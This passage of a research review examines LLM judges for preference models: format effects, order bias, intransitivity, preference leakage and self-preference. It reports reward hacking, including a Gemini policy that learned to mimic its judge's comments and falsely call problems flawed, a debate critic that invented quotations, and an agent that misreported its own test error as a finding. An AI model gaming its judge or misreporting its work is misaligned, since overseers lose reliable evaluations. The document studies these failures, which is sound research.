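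In their first test, each prompt included three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all three, then rewrote it with one of the distractors. Both versions followed the rules, so a judge asked only about the rules should have declared a tie. Four open-weight judges declared a tie for 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs when asked to compare the versions, but gave both the same score for 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs when asked to score them.

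Ties alone are weak evidence of good judgment, because a judge that gave every response a 6 would always tie. The team therefore added responses that broke one, two or three of the rules. The two larger judges generally recognized these as worse in both formats. When these responses were made more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially for those that broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same in scoring.

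The second test used real chatbot answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. The team recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the losing answer, and asked the judge again. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them. These questions have no answer key, so the flips measure sensitivity to style and are not necessarily errors. Some of the rewritten answers may have been better, although the team instructed o3-mini to leave factual claims unchanged, including wrong ones.

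Tripathi and colleagues then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive. The chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, but the ranking based on scores changed less.

Judges also name winners when their own scores show almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The model still picked winners when it compared the responses directly, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers asked again.

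### What scores miss

Scores can hide real differences between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many researchers would accept. But much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts had received good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. When the judge's scores were used to pick the best of four answers, the improvement over picking at random was only 21% of what a perfect judge would have achieved.

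Landesberg then had GPT-5 both score and compare 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% with scores to 3.9% with comparisons, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but their reference scores differed, it nearly always picked a winner in the comparison and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell many of these answers apart. The overall gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and Landesberg cautions that comparing did not help in every best-of-4 test.

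These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. In their formatting test, the responses were equally good by design, so a tie was the right answer. In Landesberg's main dataset, the reference scores tied for only 16% of pairs, so when the judge called a tie, it had usually missed a difference. Comparing responses magnifies small differences in quality or style, and a researcher who compares two preference models rarely knows in advance which kind of difference separates their picks.

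*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the detail that scores lose by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose the judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, replacing ordinary five-point scores with averages from a 100-point scale reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs.

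Developers may also have good reasons to train on scores. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), preference models trained on people's scores did much better than those trained on comparisons of the same responses, although the comparison data left out pairs that raters couldn't tell apart. A developer who trains on scores and then evaluates the model with a standard comparison judge creates the mismatch that Bansal and colleagues studied.

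### Does the judge agree with itself?

Researchers can look for such problems without human labels by asking a judge the same question in several ways. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SAGE, built from 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, much as they would come from a single model in best-of-n sampling.

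The table shows three of the thirteen judges, and a group of 20 graduate-level students who compared answers to a sample of 50 questions.

| | Verdict changed with order, easy | Verdict changed with order, hard | Scores matched comparisons, easy | Scores matched comparisons, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
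| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |
| Students | 14.5% | 33.2% | not tested | not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts depended least on the order of the responses, but its scores matched its comparisons on only a third of the hard pairs. Tied scores probably account for part of the mismatch.

Feng and colleagues conclude from the students' results that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the figures measure disagreement between people, not how often one person would change their mind when the order changed. The figures also can't show that Gemini is more consistent than a person on hard pairs.

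When a judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair, its order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair.

A judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE's order test. But among the thirteen judges, the more inconsistent ones also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89).

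Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a weaker link between consistency and accuracy when six judges ranked 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict after the two texts were swapped in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their final rankings correlated about equally well with the human one, at 0.68 and 0.69. Inconsistent verdicts on close pairs barely harmed a ranking of 200 texts. Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart predicted a judge's accuracy much better.

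This is less reassuring for evaluating preference models, where close pairs are common. Brocai and Becker accept that such pairs matter more when the systems being tested are similar. Averaging over both response orders stops a judge's preference for the first response from favouring one system, but every verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie and pulls the win rate towards 50%.

Other inconsistencies remain no matter how often researchers repeat the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) reports an audit of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models read a description of a user's preferences and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotels. One kind of question asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The other asked how much the price of one of two offers would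 have to change for the user to have no preference between them.

The two methods should give consistent answers. Suppose a model values flight A at $400 and flight B at $340, and the tickets cost $300 and $260. The user would gain $100 of value from A and $80 from B, so B would need to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. The team asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers. Depending on the model, the two methods differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%.

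The audit involved prices instead of graded responses. Ford and colleagues also collected no human answers, so the models may be at least as consistent as people. But the results are a reason not to treat a model's scores and comparisons as two noisy measurements of the same underlying values.

### Preferences that form a circle

A preference model gives each response a single number, so its preferences are transitive. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. A judge that compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B and B to C, but still prefer C to A.

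Suppose a judge considers accuracy, concision and warmth, and picks whichever response is better on two of the three. It ranks three responses as follows.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Concision | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

A judge may prefer response A to B for accuracy and warmth, B to C for accuracy and concision, and C to A for concision and warmth. No ranking fits all three verdicts. A preference model fitted to an equal number of each would give the three responses the same score.

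A circle like this can also reverse the result of an evaluation. Suppose A and B are typical responses from policies steered by two preference models, and C comes from a baseline. If B beats C and A loses to C, B's preference model looks better, even though A beats B in a direct comparison.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often judges gave intransitive verdicts when comparing the answers of three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, most often when the three chatbots were similar in quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. When GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were averaged over all the prompts, the win rates of 20 chatbots contained no cycles, but the ranking still depended on which chatbot served as the baseline. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula raised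 the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena slightly, from 0.950 to 0.964.

Full circles seem to be rare in other data too. Brocai and Becker found none in their samples. But in 4% to 29% of groups of three texts, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C or C to A. That can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

SAGE's results also point mainly to order effects. Feng and colleagues calculated how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.1 changes on hard questions. Its verdicts in the two orders conflicted on a quarter of the 15 pairs, and resolving those conflicts alone takes an average of at least 3.75 changes.

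Scores can't form a circle, because numbers always produce a ranking. The ranking may still be wrong.

### What a matched format can guarantee

If a preference model was trained on comparisons, a judge that also compares responses tests it on the kind of verdict it learned to predict. A good preference model then won't score poorly merely because the evaluation used another format. The judge may still apply different criteria from the raters, and it is still subject to the weaknesses of the comparison format.

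Matching the judge's format to the raters' can hide a flaw. If raters favoured assertive answers when comparing them, the preference model will have learned to do the same, and a judge that also compares responses may reward the policy for its assertive tone. Shared weaknesses of this kind could explain some of the advantage that Bansal and colleagues found for matched formats.

Running the evaluation in both formats is an easy way to check whether the result depends on the format. If the same preference model wins clearly in both, the format probably didn't decide the result. If the winner changes, the researcher has to decide which kind of judgment matters for the intended use. Most chatbot users read a single answer, which is closer to scoring, while best-of-n requires choosing between candidates. Human ratings used to check the judge should be in the same format as its verdicts, since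 otherwise a disagreement could come from either the format or the judge.

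## Judges related to, optimized against or weaker than the models they grade

A judge's errors do the most harm to a comparison when they favour one side. This can happen when the judge wrote the graded model's training data, when developers trained or selected the model for high scores from the judge, or when the model is better at the task than the judge, which then misses mistakes it would have made itself.

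### Preference leakage

Developers often use one strong language model both to write training data and to grade the model trained on it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this inflates the grades in *Preference Leakage*. They suspected that a model picks up habits of style and layout from its training data, and that a judge with the same habits mistakes them for quality.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers was used to train separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The students started from versions without any chat training, so that they would not have already learned another chatbot's habits. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

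The leakage score compares the win rates that two teacher models assign when they judge the same contest between their students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 62% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 38% (the numbers are invented). The average of the two is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. Gemini's student likewise gets 62% from Gemini and 38% from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is also 24% above the average. The score is the mean of the two excesses, here 24%. If the true win rate is 50%, each judge overstates its own student's win rate by 12 percentage points.

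| Teachers, each also judging | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero score in the last row shows only that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agree as judges. Without ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the score come from the same gap between the two judges. The models may simply have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's student as much as its own. A team that used Llama 3.3 to check a result judged by GPT-4o would get nearly the same answer and might wrongly conclude that leakage was not a problem.

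Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Source of the training data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
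| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the score barely fell even though the student never saw the judge's own answers, so a judge's preferences can evidently survive a second generation of training. When the team mixed the judge's answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models, the score rose with the judge's share of the data, and there was no safe threshold.

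The case most relevant to preference models is one in which the judge only labels comparisons. The team first trained a policy on human-written examples and sampled two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one, and the team trained the policy on these picks with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% from training on the judge's own answers. The policy learns less about how the judge writes from a label than from a full answer, because a label only marks which of two existing responses is better. But DPO works from a fixed set of responses. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning search for whatever the preference model scores highest, so they may pass on more of the judge's preferences.

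### Why leakage is hard to detect

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't tell whether a judge and a graded model are related. Judges can't reliably tell either. When Li and colleagues asked the three teachers to pick out their own students' responses, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. Yet BERT, a small text classifier trained for the purpose, identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The responses therefore carry clear traces of the teacher, which can sway a judge even if it can't identify their source.

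To find out which traces matter, the team had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the responses without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting neutralized style, to 9.8% for format and to 11.2% for wording. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions were much smaller. Any rewriting by a single model makes responses more alike, so some of the drop may come from that similarity rather than from removing the particular feature.

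None of these scores involves human verdicts, so the judges may disagree without either being wrong. A smaller analysis partly addresses this by using pairs that people had already judged. In each pair, one response came from a "student" model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on the output of GPT-4 or a related model. The team measured how often GPT-4 chose the student's response when people had preferred the other, and how often it chose the other response when people had preferred the student's. The first rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. The difference was 18.3 points after a change to the prompt, and asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it only to 15.6. Adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

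An unrelated judge might have made some of the same errors, because language models in general may have favored Vicuna's answers. The same doubt applies to much of the research on judges that grade their own output.

### How much self-preference remains

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. How often a judge chooses its own answers is weak evidence of bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers to isolate cases where a judge prefers its own incorrect answer.

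Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds the question hard, so another model's wrong answer might fool it too. They had the judge choose again between the same right answer and another model's wrong answer in place of its own. They count as self-preference only the difference between the judge's preference for its own wrong answer and its preference for the other model's.

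On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers. The 20.0-point difference is self-preference, and the rest is ordinary error. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly more likely to accept other models' wrong answers than its own. When four earlier studies were repeated with this comparison as a control, on 37,448 pairs, ordinary error accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

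That average gives small models as much weight as large ones, though researchers rarely choose a small model as a judge. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31% and 40% of the original effect remained on mathematics, programming and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For Llama 3.3 70B, 36% remained on MMLU, but none did on mathematics. Each of these figures comes from only 20 to 58 questions. But larger models still generally showed more self-preference after the control. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a separate study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, asking judges to reason before choosing helped some models but made the Qwen models worse.

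The replacement answers might have been wrong in less convincing ways than the judge's own. The team checked this by using only answers with the same mistake, and separately only answers from models of similar ability. The results held in both cases. On open-ended tasks, however, other language models decided which answer was better, so errors they all shared would go unnoticed.

Ordinary error can inflate a judge's own win rate without any self-preference. Suppose the judge's model and a rival answer 100 questions, and each is the only one to answer correctly on 50 of them. On the questions its own model got right, the judge picks the right answer 90% of the time. On the others, it accepts the wrong answer 34% of the time, regardless of which model wrote it. Its own model then wins 45 + 17 = 62 of the 100 comparisons, although the two models are equally good. With Qwen2.5-72B's extra 20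 points of self-preference, it would win 72. The judge makes more mistakes on the questions its own model failed, which also benefits any other model that fails on them. Roytburg and colleagues' correction therefore affects the explanation for an inflated win rate more than the win rate itself.

### One model family in several roles

These effects combine when one model family labels the training comparisons, rates the features a preference model uses, and judges the result.

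If a model from the judge's family supplied the training labels, the preference model learned to predict that family's choices, and the judge tests how well it does so. A preference model trained on human labels could predict people's choices perfectly and still score lower. If a model from the judge's family rated the features, as GPT-3.5 did for one of the compositional preference models of 2023, the judge may misread responses in the same ways.

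Self-preference matters less when comparing preference models than when comparing chatbots. If two preference models choose among responses from the same policy, the judge's bias towards that policy's writing helps both about equally and mostly cancels out. The bias doesn't cancel if the chosen responses are compared with those of a different policy, or if reinforcement learning has moved one policy's style closer to the judge's.

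A judge from another model family, such as Claude 2 in that study, offers less protection than it appears to, because the GPT-4o and Llama results suggest that models from different developers can have much the same preferences.

### Outputs selected to please the judge

Even a judge unrelated to the models it grades can fail once developers use its verdicts to train or select them. Like a preference model, it can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still reward flaws that are rare until a model is trained on the judge's verdicts.

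Suppose a policy answers 70% of questions correctly, gives ordinary wrong answers to 29%, and gives a wrong answer with a persuasive trick to 1%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong ones and all those with the trick, and the reward is the probability of acceptance. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the best policy training can reach gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty.

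| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70% | 96% | 32% |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong answers with the trick | 1% | 4% | 68% |
| Average reward | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Correct verdicts by the judge | 89% | 87% | 29% |

Moderate training against a fixed judge helps, because the judge is good at rejecting ordinary wrong answers. But the judge scores the trick slightly higher than an honest correct answer, so with stronger training the model learns to use the trick. The reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the shift.

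Evaluations of preference models usually train the policy against the preference model and use the judge only to grade the policy's outputs. This keeps the policy from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes to the extent that they differ from the preference model's. If the judge supplied the preference model's training labels, the preference model may have learned the same mistakes, and the judge will then overrate outputs that exploit them.

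Researchers can also optimize against a judge without training on its verdicts, by trying many variants of a model and keeping the one with the highest win rate. If forty preference models that people would rate as equal are each tested on 500 prompts, with a true win rate of 50%, the best will score about 55% on average by chance alone. On new prompts, its score would fall back to about 50%. But if the judge's biases also shift each model's win rate, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will score about 58% on average, and still about 55% on new prompts with the same judge. Only a different kind of rater could show that this remaining advantage is not real.

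### Google DeepMind's debate experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed a policy learning to exploit a judge on mathematics problems with known answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward through the judge's mistakes. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in the policy's favour. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement.

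The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level, soon passed it, and peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. Over the same period, the judge's verdicts correlated less and less with the truth.

The policy had learned to write comments made to look like the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the policy's steps. The team never updated the judge, so this decline came entirely from changes in its input.

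To counter this, the team had the same model also play a critic, which read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge saw both the solution and the critique. If the policy received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25, and training improved the model in both roles. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters more because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

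In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy trained directly on rewards from a language-model judge learned to exploit that judge in every setup they tried. They suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it.

The judge's weaknesses persisted under debate. In early runs, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored length. The team had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only when the policy lost, so it learned to raise minor objections to them anyway.

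The team also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The policy working alone exploited this judge faster. The critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them as real. Adding a round in which the policy replied to the critique restored most of the lost accuracy.

The policy also exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that distracting features sway comparisons more than scores. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside the policy was no better than no critic.

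The experiment concerned training, so it does not show whether a critique would help a judge evaluate a finished policy. It also used problems with a single right answer. On questions of taste, Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to be worse at telling a sound argument from a persuasive one. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest keeping a more powerful judge out of training and treating its verdicts as the truth, much as the gold-model experiments did.

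### Judges weaker than the models they grade

A judge that is unrelated to a model and played no part in its training can still be unable to assess its work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as 3D models, floor plans and animated advertisements. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least as good. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an attempt to automate this evaluation.

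The judge was an AI agent that opened both versions in real applications and inspected them. The developers tuned a single acceptance threshold on four older systems so that the judge's overall acceptance rate matched the evaluators' 3.3%. They then applied the same threshold to two newer models.

| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
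| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the systems was nevertheless close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated rates to the difficulty of grading such work. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic rendering of it. The 3D model was malformed, and GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine its shapes. Today's agents are weakest at operating professional software, so a judge built from one tends to miss faults in the work of the agents it grades.

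The tuning could not have prevented this, because it set the judge's average for systems whose bad work mostly looked bad, and the newer models produce bad work that looks good. If the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, those projects account for 6.25 points of its 17.9% acceptance rate. The other 11.65 points must come from the 93.75% of projects that people rejected, so the judge accepted at least 12.4% of the rejected work. For Opus 4.8, the minimum is 11.4%. For the older systems, the rate was at most about 3.4%, even if everything the judge accepted was a mistake. The judge therefore became at least three times as likely to accept unacceptable work, with its threshold unchanged.

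The ranking was still correct because a judge with inaccurate acceptance rates can rank systems correctly as long as it accepts better systems' work more often. The newer models' work was better in both substance and appearance, so a judge that responded mostly to appearance still put them ahead of the older ones.

The judge did not reproduce the size of the differences that people found. People put GPT-5.5 about 3 points ahead of the older systems, while the judge put it about 15 points ahead. Between the two new models, people found a difference of 2.1 points, while the judge found only 0.9 points, or two projects out of 240. A judge can therefore greatly exaggerate progress between generations and almost miss the difference between two close competitors.

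Two preference models used to steer the same policy are usually close in quality, and one may be better because it steers the policy away from outputs that only look good. A judge fooled by such outputs could even rank the two models in the wrong order. A threshold tuned on last year's models wouldn't prevent this, because the judge's error depends on the outputs it grades.

The Center for AI Safety also cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. Its automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. OpenAI, too, advises against treating the grader as a full replacement for experts.

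### Telling weakness from self-preference

Weakness and self-preference can be hard to tell apart. A judge might choose its own flawed work over a better human version because it favours its own style, or because it can't detect the flaws. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

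An earlier round of the tests in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) shows the kind of fault a model may fail to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer made a simple one. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average and did worse on open-ended tasks that called for judgment.

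A model that draws an overly complicated chart because it doesn't recognize why a simple one is better may make the same error when grading. It might then prefer its own chart to a simpler human one without favoring its own work as such. Roytburg and colleagues' control could separate poor judgment from self-preference by having the model compare the human chart with another model's equally flawed attempt. If the model chose that attempt as often as its own, the cause would be poor judgment, and switching to a different judge with the same weakness would not help.

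## Training on general and protocol-specific preferences together

A preference model or a judge may apply the wrong criteria because it has seen too few examples labelled under the right ones. Few developers can afford a large dataset labelled under their own protocol, but generic preference data is plentiful and often free. A common remedy is to train on many generic comparisons and a smaller set that the intended raters labelled using the intended criteria and format. Developers can train the preference model, the judge, or both this way.

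### The mixed loss

Each dataset has its own loss, which is the average of the usual logarithmic penalty over its comparisons. The mixed loss is a weighted average of the two:

L = (1 − a) × L_generic + a × L_specific

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the protocol-specific examples count. The generic comparisons span thousands of subjects and teach the model to notice faults that almost any rater would mark down, such as a wrong sum or an answer to a different question. The protocol-specific examples teach it the intended trade-offs, such as how much detail to give up for caution.

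If a developer pools the datasets without reweighting them, a is the specific examples' share of the pool. If the health service with the brief, cautious chatbot adds 95,000 generic comparisons to 5,000 of its own, a is only 0.05. To raise it to 0.5, the service must weight each of its own comparisons 19 times as heavily as a generic one, and at that weight the model may start to memorize them.

### When generic and specific labels conflict

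Suppose the ibuprofen question appears in both datasets with the same two responses. The generic labellers always choose the detailed response, and the health service's labellers always choose the brief one that sends the patient to a pharmacist. The generic labels carry 80% of the weight on this pair and the service's labels 20%. The model sees only the question and the responses, so it can't tell whose criteria apply and has to settle on one score gap, g, between the detailed response and the brief one. Its average penalty is

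−0.8 ln σ(g) − 0.2 ln σ(−g)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The slope of this curve is σ(g) − 0.8, so the penalty is lowest when σ(g) is 0.8. That happens at g = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the detailed response.

The service's labels narrow the gap, but the detailed response still scores higher. Best-of-n selects the response with the higher score, so it picks the detailed one every time rather than four times in five. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because a gap of 1.39 is already the best possible fit. At equal weights the gap is zero and the choice is arbitrary. If the service's labels have more weight than the general ones, the brief response scores higher, but the model also applies the service's rule to everyone else's questions.

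Real datasets rarely contain the same pair twice, but the same thing happens with similar pairs, which are common. A model can learn both sets of criteria only if its input shows which set applies. Sometimes the topic is enough. If every protocol-specific example begins with a client speaking to a therapist, the model can learn one standard for therapy and another for everything else. But a health service's patients ask much the same questions as other people, so its developers would have to write the rule into the input.

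### Mixtures that the prompt keeps apart

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a preference model on one of the first large mixtures, which combined 135,296 comparisons that people had labelled for helpfulness with 182,831 that a language model had labelled for harmlessness. If each comparison counted equally, a was about 0.57. For each harmlessness comparison, the language model was given two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and the probability it assigned to each response became the training target. The mixture depended on prompts that made clear which quality was at stake. The harmlessness prompts usually did so because they were attempts to provoke harmful answers.

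Crowdworkers then compared the policies in conversation and, at a given level of helpfulness, found the policy trained with AI harmlessness labels less harmful than the one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the instructions had changed. The people who labelled the older harmlessness data had chosen the less harmful response, which often meant rewarding an evasive refusal. The crowdworkers in the new test were told that, when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request and gave an explanation. Bai and colleagues believe this change narrowed the measured gap in harmlessness between the policy trained on both kinds of human label and one trained only to be helpful. The change probably also favoured the policy trained with AI labels, because the policy trained on both kinds of human label had learned from labels collected under the old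 instructions. A mismatch in protocol can evidently distort a comparison even when every rater in the test is human.

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested the drawbacks of narrow labels. They trained one preference model on AI labels made under principles aimed at five traits, such as a stated desire for power. They trained another on the same questions and responses, but with AI labels based only on which response was better for humanity. The narrow model did somewhat better on nine tests closely related to the five traits. The broad model was least accurate at identifying insistence on a self-identity, where it chose correctly just under 60% of the time.

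The broad model did better than the narrow models on 500 comparisons of ordinary harmfulness and on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Among the narrow models, the larger ones were better at recognizing the traits but worse at recognizing ordinary harmfulness. These results are a reason to keep general data in the mixture, although the team didn't train a preference model on both sets of labels together.

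### The counselling experiment

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, tested a mixture of general and counselling-specific comparisons, keeping the total amount of data fixed. They worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a good reply to a counselling client, such as empathy, encouraging self-exploration and respecting the client's readiness to change. Language models wrote four replies to each client's message, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. They averaged each reply's scores and kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. The general comparisons came from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They trained three preference models, each with 8 billion parameters and each on 10,000 pairs.

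| Training pairs | Accuracy on counselling test | Accuracy on RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3% | 74.5% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 counselling, 5,000 general | 95.8% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| 10,000 general | 85.5% | 88.8% | 87.1% |

Replacing half the counselling pairs with general ones lowered the score on the counselling test by half a point and raised the RewardBench score by 15 points. The model trained on the mixture also scored 0.8 points higher on RewardBench than the one trained on general data alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere in the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2 scored 86.6%, 2.2 points below the one in the table.

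This was an easy case for mixing general and counselling preferences. Clients' messages differ from most other prompts, so the model could learn separate standards without a stated rule. The standards also rarely conflicted, since the model trained only on general data already agreed with 85.5% of the counselling labels. The experiment used only one mixing ratio, and its result is weak evidence about how mixing would work for a protocol that reverses the generic choice on 40% of prompts.

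### Stating the rule in the input

If each comparison comes with a stated rule, the model can learn a different score gap for the same pair under each rule. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to test this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote prompts, each with two responses and two criteria that favour opposite responses. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion is whether the essay gives nutritional and historical facts, and the other is whether it covers the effect on the food industry. Since switching the criterion always reverses the correct choice, a model that isn't given the criterion should score 50%.

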